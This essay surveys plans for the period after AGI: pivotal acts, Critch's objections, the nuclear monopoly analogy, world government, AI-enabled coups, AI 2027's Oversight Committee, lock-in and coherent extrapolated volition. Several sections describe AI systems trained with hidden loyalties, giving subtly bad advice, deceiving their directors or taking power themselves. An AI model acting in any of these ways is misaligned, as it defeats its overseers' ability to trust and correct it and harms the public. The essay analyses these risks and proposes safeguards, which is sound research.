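The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, set out the reasoning in a fundraising post (MIRI 2017). It worked backwards from a good long-term future, which humanity would choose during a stable period much like the long reflection. People can't deliberate calmly when they are about to be killed, so somebody must first end the "acute risk period", when anyone might build a catastrophic AI. Ending it would take a powerful new technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any such technology, so AGI would have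 to help develop it.

MIRI wanted this AGI to be "minimal", or no more capable than it needed to be for a few concrete tasks in science and engineering, because every extra capability would make alignment harder. The project that built it would need tight security, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, and enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. The developers would have to understand what each part of the system was working on. MIRI didn't believe any existing project met these conditions.

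A later post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, corrected readers who thought MIRI planned to build the AGI itself. The list described the most likely way for the world to reach a good outcome, if it reached one at all. MIRI's own work concerned only the earliest step, steering researchers towards kinds of AI that people could align.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the leading project must carry out a "pivotal act" while few others have AGI. By this he meant a single very large task that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even if the big developers all held back, weaker ones would eventually gain the same ability, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing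 better algorithms.

His standard example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that most developers use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate it. He meant it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, and chose it because he thought the public would find every known pivotal act unacceptable.

Yudkowsky argued that no AI too weak to be dangerous could prevent all other AGI, though many people have looked for a gentler act that such an AI could carry out. If such a weak AI could do this, people probably could already, and they can't, because other people as capable as they are would oppose them. He concluded that the AI would have to be powerful enough to be deadly if its makers had aligned it badly. Its makers also couldn't train it in the usual way, on a great many attempts at the task, because they couldn't let it fail a thousand times at disabling the world's chips.

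This is a good argument against plans such as having an AI write persuasive articles about safety, but it doesn't prove that no weak pivotal act exists. AI can already do some narrow things that people can't, such as predicting the shapes of huge numbers of proteins, without being dangerous in general. A narrow system might likewise change what governments can agree to or enforce. But nobody has described one that would clearly be enough, despite years of searching.

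Other proposed acts involve less destruction. In one, an AGI develops a way to copy human minds onto computers and then runs fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would do more than 27 years of thinking in a day, which might be enough to solve alignment before anyone else built a dangerous AI. Another proposal has thousands of these fast-thinking people watch AI projects around the world and step in only where they see danger. That would spare most of the world's computers, but the people running the scheme would still be policing every country without its consent.

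### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch rejected the idea that the first team to build safe AGI should use it to disable everyone else's hardware. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed this. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world let unsafe projects continue, one of them would probably cause it eventually. But he didn't think it followed that the team should attack those projects. He argued that well before the team had AGI, it would probably have built other things that astonished people. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders could help regulate AI.

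He also worried about the harm the plan would do in the years before anyone could carry it out. A company that planned to shut down its competitors would have to hire people who could accept that. They would distrust other organisations, which would distrust them in return, and as the company grew they would start to distrust their colleagues. Staff might decide to act against the plan. If the company eventually got a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it before its competitors could defend themselves.

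A plan to attack competitors' machines can do harm even if nobody carries it out. The competitors would find out about it, because employees change jobs and talk. They would then expect to lose their work, and might fear for their lives if an attack went wrong. Each would have a new reason to finish first and to take more risks. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this fear would raise the teams' enmity, which would make disaster more likely.

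Critch thought humanity should develop ways to forcibly shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to use them. An attack designed by an AGI would be especially risky, since the AGI might be deceiving the people who thought they were directing it.

As an alternative, Critch proposed a "pivotal process", in which many institutions bring about a large change together. For example, several states and companies might each make their own part of the internet more secure and install emergency systems that could shut down computers running rogue AI. If a single company imposed these changes, that would be a pivotal act. Critch thought the shared version would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and more practical because nobody would alarm others by preparing to change the whole world alone, but he didn't predict that humanity would manage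 it.

### The case for acting anyway

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emergency shutdown system, monitor every computer in the world, and decide what to do about a country that refused. He also asked how much violence Critch had in mind and who would keep the enforcers friendly to the public. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening these plans are, and that a vague plan can sound mild just because it leaves out the frightening part.

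His point that a worldwide ban needs coercion holds for any plan of this kind, even one that divides the work among many institutions. But dividing the work can let the institutions check one another, and let governments use legal authority that a company doesn't have.

A second reply is that Critch was too hopeful about outsiders. One reader wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts mostly imagine a world like today's, in which few powerful organisations share their fears. Saying that the United Nations should deal with the problem doesn't help them if they can't persuade it to. Many of them would agree that a pivotal act probably wouldn't work, but they think regulation is even less likely to. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made a similar point in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since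 there isn't one, he thinks the job of preventing catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it.

Another defender of pivotal acts compared the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when American regulators held back tests. This reduced the potential harm from bad tests but increased the harm from the disease. Extra approvals might likewise make a careful AI project less likely to cause a disaster but give a careless one time to catch up.

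The strength of this argument depends on how likely disaster is by default. If the next project will almost certainly kill everyone, even a reckless attempt to stop it could be worth making, but if the chance is 10 per cent, an attempt that might start a war or set loose a badly aligned AI could easily be the greater danger. Time matters as well, because a pivotal process that takes ten years is too slow for someone who expects catastrophe in two. One of Critch's readers described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A team with unlimited technical ability wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, and a ruler with unlimited political ability wouldn't need advanced technology, but real projects have limited amounts of both.

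Some critics thought the term "pivotal act" misled people. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* argued that it encourages people to look for heroic actions, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, a discussion of Critch's essay, one commenter asked what the team is supposed to do after it destroys the chips, since every government on Earth would then regard it as an enemy. The nearest government might arrest the team and take its AGI. A team that could prevent this, and could stop anyone from building new chips, would have something close to the powers of a world government. If a state destroyed the chips, arrest would be less of a risk, but the state would still have to stop other countries from building new ones.

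### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and that monopoly might have let it dictate terms to the world.

The United States had built the atomic bomb because of a race. Otto Frisch, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, recalled that the idea of a bomb was fairly obvious and that German scientists had very probably had it too. Gwern argues that the project's leaders should have reconsidered once it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Finishing the bomb would make other countries want one, above all the Soviet Union, and the leaders had not settled what would happen then. Niels Bohr, another physicist, had tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate before an arms race began. He interested President Roosevelt in the idea, but a meeting with Winston Churchill went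 badly and Roosevelt deferred to Churchill.

Bertrand Russell proposed forced disarmament in *The bomb and civilization* (1945), published nine days after the bombing of Nagasaki. He expected the Soviet Union and the British Empire to start making bombs soon, so he wanted the United States to act while it was still far ahead. Countries that wanted to keep their arms would have to join an American alliance and share their military secrets. An international authority would then take over the world's uranium, all existing bombs and the factories that made them, and guard them with its own armed forces. Russell thought that nobody could resist such an authority and that wars would cease.

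Russell kept proposing versions of this in articles and speeches until at least January 1948, and historians still disagree about what he was advocating. According to one account, he always accepted a probability of war and changed only his estimate of how long it would last. Ray Perkins disagrees, because Russell apparently believed that the threat would be enough. Perkins describes the policy as conditional: the West should fight the Soviet Union unless it agreed, under threat of war, to international control of atomic weapons. David Blitz distinguishes advocating a preventive war from advocating the threat of one in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*

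The distinction matters less than it seems when judging the plan. If the Soviet Union refused, the United States would have to fight or admit that it had been bluffing. Stalin could also reason that a democracy tired of war probably wouldn't start another.

Russell's views damaged his reputation. In November 1950, after he made further comments on an American lecture tour, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on "the desirability of a preventive war", according to Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*. The club called such views incompatible with his position as its president.

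Americans seriously discussed using their nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes one option, which was to build up the arsenal and then threaten other countries with it. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing the Soviet Union at once. Gwern calls that plan viable in theory but says it was never going to happen. The US government instead offered international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan. After the Soviet Union rejected the offer, the US let its monopoly expire.

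Bostrom's explanation is that a nuclear war of conquest would have done too much moral, economic, political and human harm. Einstein had warned that even a victory would leave Western Europe in far worse ruin than Germany was already in, and that the winners would spend generations rebuilding it and policing the Soviet Union. He thought this was the least destructive victory possible, and that few responsible people believed the damage would be even that limited. He preferred to found a world federation without the Soviet Union and wait for it to change its mind about joining. If it never did, he thought, nothing more would be lost.

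### What carries over to AI

The case is good evidence that a government with an advantage won't necessarily use it. The United States had four years, far longer than the lead in Gwern's challenge. It knew that its monopoly was temporary, and well-known people were urging it to act. It still chose to make an offer that its rival could refuse, and then to wait. A government with a one-year lead in AI would have less time to decide and might be less sure how far ahead it was.

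But the drawbacks that restrained the United States might be smaller with AI. A bomb can destroy a city but can't occupy a country or find a hidden laboratory. If superintelligence could disarm a rival with little bloodshed, Einstein's objections would be much weaker, and leaders who would never order a nuclear war might order such an attack. They would have to trust a prediction about a weapon that nobody had used, and if the prediction was wrong, the attack could still lead to nuclear war.

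Convergence Analysis points out several other differences between AI and the atomic bomb. An atomic bomb can't shoot down another bomb, but AI can help with defence, so a leader in AI might be able to protect itself even if it let rivals catch up. AI also has many peaceful uses. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose medicines and economic growth as well as a weapon, so it would resist a ban on AI harder than a ban on the bomb. AI is also easier to copy. The Soviet Union still needed years to build a bomb after its spies took secrets from Los Alamos, whereas a thief who stole a finished model could run it on existing chips.

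The largest difference between AGI and the bomb is what happens if the leader does nothing. The United States waited after 1945 while the Soviet Union built its own bomb, and the two countries have avoided nuclear war since, partly because a bomb doesn't go off by itself. If Yudkowsky is right about alignment, a second or third AGI project could be fatal even if nobody meant any harm, so waiting would be a disaster. Acting would also be more dangerous if he is right, because the leader would have to rely on its own AGI to stop the others.

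## Who would hold power after the win?

A project that could stop everyone else from building AGI could probably also force them to do many other things. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give the reasoning behind Forethought's claim that such a project could become a de facto world government. They present the essay as work in progress.

### How a project becomes a government

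The argument has five steps:

1. If people can align AGI at all, the first project to build it has to decide what goals and rules to give it.
2. Unless someone arranges otherwise, the project's governing board will have the final say, including when the rules are unclear or somebody wants to change them.
3. The board will therefore control the AGI and the more advanced systems that follow it.
4. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, those systems will give the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others act quickly to prevent it.
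5. The project will then be a de facto world government. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice.

MacAskill and Hadshar think this is plausible enough to affect how people should set up the first AGI project, but they don't claim it will happen. They also list milder outcomes, such as one in which competitors soon catch up and today's governments cope.

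The argument fails if the project can't align its AGI. The project also might not be the one that chooses the AGI's goals. A legislature could set the basic rules by law, as long as it acted while it could still enforce them.

Whether the first project to build AGI gains a decisive advantage depends partly on how close its rivals are. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observes that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026. In its scenario, two of them trail the leader by only a month. If capability doubled every month, the leader's AI would be only twice as capable as theirs, which might not be enough to dominate anyone. But this check on the leader would disappear if the government merged the companies.

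The winner could break a promise to give up its decisive advantage, just as it could break the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China. Other countries might be able to enforce the promise if they kept something the project needed, such as a part for its chips or one of several keys required to retrain the AI. Without such leverage, even a well-meaning board would be a government of sorts, because everyone else's independence would depend on its restraint.

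### What the leading developers have written down

MacAskill and Hadshar's claim about the board describes what would happen by default, and the companies' own documents mostly support it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The charter gives nobody outside the organisation the power to enforce this. Under the October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules outrank instructions from the businesses and people who use the models.

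Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its board. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives the company's official decision-making processes final authority when the people instructing a model disagree about safety. It also instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the shareholder votes.

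Anthropic's refusal rule departs most clearly from the default because it limits what the company itself can order the model to do. But Anthropic could train its next model without the rule. The rule protects outsiders only if someone plotting to take power can't retrain the model or would be caught doing it.

Formal authority can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week he was back and most of the directors who had removed him had lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company couldn't run without its employees. A company with AGI could run without them, so a threat to resign would no longer settle such a dispute, and whoever could give the AI instructions would probably win.

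### A company, a state or a coalition

If a company won, its AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's system of governance. MacAskill and Hadshar think obedience to the chief executive would probably mean autocracy. Obedience to the governance system would be risky too, since a chief executive could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, make a deal with them, or start to ignore them. Even if the governance system worked, the largest shareholders, a tiny fraction of humanity, would be running the world. Corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested for that purpose.

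The main outside check on a company is its own government, which MacAskill and Hadshar expect to take the company over. A private win would then become a state project that officials had assembled hastily and without other countries. This is one reason MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a government to lead from the start. They also think that governments have more legitimacy than companies, and that democracy is the best way tried so far to control political power.

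One reader replied that nobody has tried democracy under conditions in which elected officials might be able to seize enormous power very quickly. The officials in charge might align the AGI to their own interests, just as a company's managers might. MacAskill and Hadshar concede in a footnote that a government-led project could increase the concentration of power, because governments face fewer checks than companies do. Other countries provide the outside checks on a state. Courts, a legislature and elections also check it at home, but only if officials and soldiers comply with them.

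MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition of democracies because its members could stop one another. In their simple model, the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of being someone who would try to make the project autocratic. That is the risk with one leader in charge, but it falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, if the leaders of four countries would all have to cooperate in the attempt.

The risk is this small only if a takeover needs all four leaders. If any three could take over together, it rises to about 2.7 per cent. If one country hosted the data centres and its leader could seize them, it returns to 20 per cent, whatever the coalition's voting rules were. The leaders are also independent in the model, but authoritarian movements spread across borders. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a movement that captured all four governments, adding more members like them wouldn't push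 the risk below 5 per cent.

Another of the essay's readers similarly objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their fellow citizens, so political factions might compete for control of the whole coalition as if it were a single country. This reader would design global governance to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible, especially failures with a common cause.

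Under the model, however, there is a strong reason not to leave one country in charge for long. Each new leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to seize the project, so over four successive leaders the chance that at least one would try is 59 per cent.

The coalition that MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind would probably include the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Some of these are close American allies, and others make products essential to chip factories. Together they have about 750 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. MacAskill and Hadshar think that including everyone else would matter much less than avoiding autocracy. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million makes the number of people represented 10⁸ times larger, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion makes it only about ten times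 larger. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the likely member countries.

The comparison of numbers works only if the citizens of the member countries influence the project. If eight heads of government made the decisions in secret, the number of people whose views counted might be closer to eight than to 750 million. Also, 31 per cent is a large minority, and it could win an election in one of the member countries.

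A coalition would also face less resistance from outside. It would have more military power than any single member, it could include the entire chip supply chain, and it would leave fewer potential enemies. So its members would have to restrain it themselves. To give excluded countries less reason to steal the model or attack the project, MacAskill and Hadshar would offer them large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. But MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal say. The excluded countries would have trouble enforcing the coalition's assurances after the win.

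### How a few insiders could take over

The people formally in charge of the project may not stay in charge. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group, whether company leaders or public officials, could use advanced AI to seize power.

Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs many people to help, or at least not to resist. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do all these jobs, a leader could replace the people most likely to refuse.

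A leader might do this openly. *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, gives the example of a president who, as commander-in-chief, insists on commanding military AI directly. If developers had trained the AI hard to follow orders but only half-heartedly to follow the law, it might carry out any order that wasn't flagrantly illegal.

Insiders might also give an AI a hidden loyalty, training it to serve one person or group while behaving normally for everyone else. Companies, ministries and armies would adopt it, believing it worked for them. By then AI would be doing most of the work of training new AI, so a disloyal system could build the same loyalty into its successors. A chief executive whose AI openly obeyed him could order it to make every later model secretly obey him too, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this probably wouldn't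 be illegal.

Another danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to an AI far better than any other at hacking, designing weapons or political strategy. They could use it to plan every alliance and campaign while their opponents relied on human advisers or weaker models. They could also let opponents use the AI but have it give those opponents subtly bad advice.

A plotter who relied on AI to seize power would have to trust it. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that such a person can't easily also have people keep the AI under control. A misaligned system might then take power itself. That risk gives a cautious plotter a good reason to wait, but a reckless one could cause an AI takeover as well as a coup.

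Nobody has seen a coup of this kind, and *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about routes to lock-in, notes that there has been little empirical work on the threat. The claim that rulers need fewer people when they can use machines instead is based on how coups and dictatorships have worked so far. It is more speculative to claim that insiders could hide a loyalty from competent auditors, because that depends on how good auditing becomes.

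### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and to apply those rules to the developers' own leaders. Outside auditors would test models for hidden loyalties, and strong internal security would stop employees from tampering with training. Developers would share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, and publish enough about their models for outsiders to notice if some people had access to much better ones.

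Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and not let any one official direct enough of it to stage a coup. They would also avoid centralising AI development unless it was really necessary. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that in a constitutional crisis, military AI could follow its best interpretation of the law, or stay out and leave the matter to human soldiers.

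Some of these measures would protect against one kind of plotter but not another. If the army bought AI from four companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's AI would affect only part of the army. But a president who legally commanded all four systems could give them the same order. An AI that stayed out of a crisis would leave the outcome to human soldiers, which is reassuring only while they are still strong enough to decide it. The auditors also need protection from the people they audit. If the president appoints and dismisses them, they will be better at finding a plot by an engineer than one by the president.

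When legislators act may matter even more. They can demand audits and shared access while the government still depends on people who could resign, leak documents or refuse orders. After AI has replaced those people, legislators would be asking the strongest group in the country to limit itself. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill gives another reason to expect ordinary people to have less influence by then. He expects human labour to become worthless soon after AGI, while those who can afford the most computing power will have the best thinking. Strikes would achieve little, and a government that taxed AI companies wouldn't need to tax its citizens' income.

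A reader replied that many people own investments, and suggested national funds that would hold shares in AI infrastructure and pay dividends to citizens. The payments could keep people comfortable but wouldn't give them much power over the government, because the shares' value would depend on the willingness of the government's courts and police to enforce ownership.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

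*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, a race leads to disaster. The other, the "slowdown", shows what might happen if the winning project aligned its AI. *AI 2027* presents the slowdown as a forecast of how people might muddle through, and doesn't recommend it.

In October 2027, a whistleblower at OpenBrain, the leading company in the story, reveals that its best AI may be working against the company. The US government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which votes 6–4 to slow down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

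OpenBrain's written rules for its AI are vague about who is in command, though they seem to place the company's leadership at the top. Some of the people involved think about taking over the world, but none of them tries. Some object on moral grounds, and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Engineers have also just rebuilt the AI to reason in plain English, which makes a hidden loyalty much easier to detect.

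The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, one of whom is the president. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules. All members can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others.

The 2028 presidential election is the first serious test of the arrangement. The vice-president is running, and the AI would be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee decides to give both parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because its members know somebody would tell the press if it didn't. When voters ask who controls the AI, the vice-president vaguely describes the committee as a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent argues that Congress should be in charge. The vice-president answers that Congress would be too slow, and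 he wins easily.

These safeguards work because the members disagree and watch one another. They would do much less to stop a united committee, since voters and Congress can't read the records. The approval rule could also keep the committee in power, because if it gives each member a veto, one member could block a transfer of control to Congress. If each member independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 65 per cent with ten members and 88 per cent with twenty.

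Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't think the committee can hold this much power for long while leaving democracy mostly alone. They expect people to eventually understand what the committee controls and demand it back. The committee would then have to give way or use the AI to end democracy, and they find both plausible. A split committee might hand control to Congress, because members who oppose a takeover could expose it, and the others might not want to defend it in public. But some members may be ambitious, and some may fear that a more open government would use AI to uncover their past crimes. The AI might also offer them a non-violent plan that was almost certain to succeed. Because the AI would have foreseen all this, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect the members to have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, before the public knew about it.

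In one scenario, AI systems have helped overthrow the Chinese government by 2030, and countries are joining a world federation that is called the United Nations but is clearly under American control. This is close to the outcome MacAskill and Hadshar describe. The president is the only member of the committee who was elected, and only Americans could vote in that election.

In their introduction to a 2026 podcast episode, Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Their description is bleaker than the slowdown ending, in which the committee might still give up control. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it does recommend, in which the technology's power spreads widely and people can still reverse course.

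### Why such power could last

Dictatorships have always ended eventually. Dictators grow old and die, and their successors want different things. Officials turn against the regime, subjects revolt, and other countries invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), argue that AGI could remove nearly all these causes. An institution might then pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

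The institution would first put its goals into AI systems, which don't age and which it can copy exactly. Later generations reinterpret a written constitution, but an AI that understood the founders' intentions could apply them to new cases. The institution might keep a detailed simulation of a founder's brain to consult. To prevent gradual change, it could regularly restore its AI systems from stored originals. AI would also do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the institution wouldn't depend on people who might change their minds.

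Keeping copies of the goals would protect them from accidental damage. Suppose the institution keeps five copies, compares them regularly and corrects any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage between checks, three or more will be damaged only about once in 100,000 checks. More copies or more frequent checks would make this rarer. Storing the copies far apart would protect them from local disasters.

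If the AI had misunderstood its founders, or had a flaw that appeared only in unfamiliar situations, every copy would have the same fault. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore assume that people have solved alignment very well. The institution would also need to be strong enough to defeat any outside threat, or to reach a lasting agreement with the other powers. The three researchers argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible, but the winner might not choose it.

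A democratic coalition might use the same methods to preserve something good, such as freedom of speech or a guarantee that no one could ever take absolute power. But it would be preserving its own understanding of those things, and people who later found a mistake in that understanding might be unable to correct it.

A new regime would be easiest to remove early, before it had replaced its human soldiers and officials or spread its systems widely. MacAskill suggests that any new institution governing superintelligence should expire unless its members renew it. He also suggests that, before anyone is able to seize resources in space, countries should agree that doing so is illegal. Both rules would need enforcing, and no one could enforce the expiry date against an institution that commanded the only army.

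## Why do the plans say so little about what follows?

The people building AGI may not have thought much about what comes after it. By April 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like in detail. He wrote that most clearly hadn't given it much thought, and that he never heard of a plan that went much beyond "we'll solve alignment while avoiding an arms race". The closest thing he found was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which left out almost everything about power, the state and the role of people after AGI.

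This is one man's recollection of private conversations. He doesn't say how many people he asked, and some may have had plans they didn't want to share. But he knew the field from the inside. Forethought's *Politics and power post automation* says he spent an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

A lack of thought can't be the whole explanation, though, because some people who have thought about the aftermath for decades still leave it open and give reasons for doing so.

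### Survival first

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes at length, that humanity should first reach existential security, then hold a long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. On this view, questions about what the future should contain can wait until humanity is no longer in danger of extinction.

Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that if nobody can align a superintelligence, its makers' intentions won't affect the outcome. He therefore compared arguing over its goals to holding the victory party before winning the battle, and thought people did it because it was easy and fun. To discourage them, he announced that members of a mailing list would have to donate $10 to his institute for 48 hours of speculation about the world his proposed AI would create.

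Survival comes first in the sense that a good future depends on it, but that doesn't mean it should get all the attention. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the survivors can expect a future a tenth as good as the best possible one. Removing all the remaining risk would raise the expected value of the future from 8 per cent of the best to 10 per cent. Making the survivors' future twice as good would raise it to 16 per cent. If the survivors could already expect 90 per cent of the best, survival would matter much more. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) makes a general case for working on how good the future will be as well as on survival.

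Yudkowsky himself warned in 2004 that a project could succeed at everything else and still fail by giving the AI a bad task. He wrote that most revolutions that succeed go on to wreak havoc.

The order of the phases is also a problem. A project that makes the world safe by stopping everyone else from building AGI has already settled who is in charge, so the survivors would begin their discussion under its rule.

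### The long reflection

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes an interview in which William MacAskill describes what the long reflection might be like. The risk of extinction would be close to zero, and people would have far better technology and knowledge than today. Perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable before settling other star systems or committing civilisation to one direction.

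The case for waiting this long is that even careful thinkers make terrible moral mistakes. MacAskill points out that Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery. People today are probably making errors that their descendants will find just as shocking. The delay would also be short compared with what might follow. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is a thousandth of one per cent of that. Other suggested lengths range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps a million years".

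A long reflection presupposes that somebody holds enough power to keep the world safe and is willing to wait. Stocker argues that reaching that point would already settle many of the questions people are supposed to reflect on. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to have either is something the reflection should decide. Enhancing human intelligence so that people can reflect better would also settle a question meant for the reflection.

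Keeping the reflection going would be as hard as starting it. Any group that expected to gain by settling space first would have a reason to break the pause. The more people expected somebody to break it, the less reason they would have to keep waiting. If the risk of a break were one in 10,000 each year, the reflection would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 95,000.

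Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold people to a long reflection. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right about lock-in, AGI could make an institution stable enough to do this. But a government able to protect a reflection for 10,000 years could also ignore its conclusions.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the whole idea of a long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that ordinary changes in habits, expectations and technology add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing these for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks it should be called "world government". People would get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

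One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of his post, accepted that this was worrying but preferred it to extinction, or to economic competition that changed human values beyond recognition. Another pointed out that AGI will probably arrive long before a reflection lasting centuries could reach any conclusions. So in a single-project plan, the reflection has to come after the project wins the race to AGI, with that project as its guardian.

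AI might shorten the guardian's wait. Stocker cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer could do a million times as much computation in one second as all human brains have done in history. If moral philosophy mostly requires thinking for longer, such a machine might finish it in days, but somebody would still have to govern while others built the machine.

Stocker also doubts that philosophy works like this. People who reflect inside a particular society may defend whatever that society depends on, as Aristotle did. Good values may also conflict so deeply that there is no single answer. The reflection would then end in a bargain or a vote, and the guardian's power would still matter. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds the worry that holding back physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress.

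### Extrapolating humanity's wishes

Yudkowsky proposed having the AI work out what people want. He introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds in enough detail to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then look for wishes these improved people share, and act on those.

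The AI would count the strength of a wish as well as the number of people who hold it, so a firm conviction held by 10 per cent might outweigh a vague preference held by 60 per cent. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If it couldn't predict what people would decide, it would leave their options open, and if human wishes proved hopelessly chaotic, it should shut down safely. Before publishing the essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt the rules for weighing wishes, because a process built on compromise might find it hard to replace itself with something better.

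The process had to be replaceable. He called it an "initial dynamic", and its main job would be to find out what humanity wanted in its place, which could be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the proposal's main problems are that it would be extremely hard to build and that human values may not converge. Even if both problems were solved, its designers would first have to decide whose wishes counted. Yudkowsky would have started with all the humans alive at the time and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. He worried that extrapolating infants' wishes separately could turn the infants into something no longer human, so he wanted everyone else's wishes to affect what happened to them.

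He also admitted that 80 per cent of people might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He wouldn't write a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought programmers who fixed the answer in advance would be taking over the world. He chose a collective process over one that granted each person's wishes separately because the collective could vote to switch to the individual version, but the individual version could not be switched to a collective one. That is a reasonable argument for keeping options open, but somebody who cares most about individual rights, or about animals, could fairly say that starting with a collective process had already decided the matter against them.

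Its designers would also have to give up power. Under Yudkowsky's rules, they could stop the AI but not steer it. If the first result looked terrible, they could try a different starting point, but no more than three in all. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Until the designers gave up control of the AI, they would control everything, and so would anyone who could give them orders, such as a company's board or a president. Those people would also have to make the AI stop obeying them.

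### Asking the AGI

A looser version of delegation is to build AGI and then ask it what to do. Gwern calls this "an unserious response" in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, and says it is no plan at all if the AGI can offer only options its owner has already refused.

Gwern's objection isn't conclusive, because an AGI might find an option that nobody has thought of, or a way to make an existing one acceptable. But nobody can know in advance whether it will, so a project that relies on this is taking a gamble.

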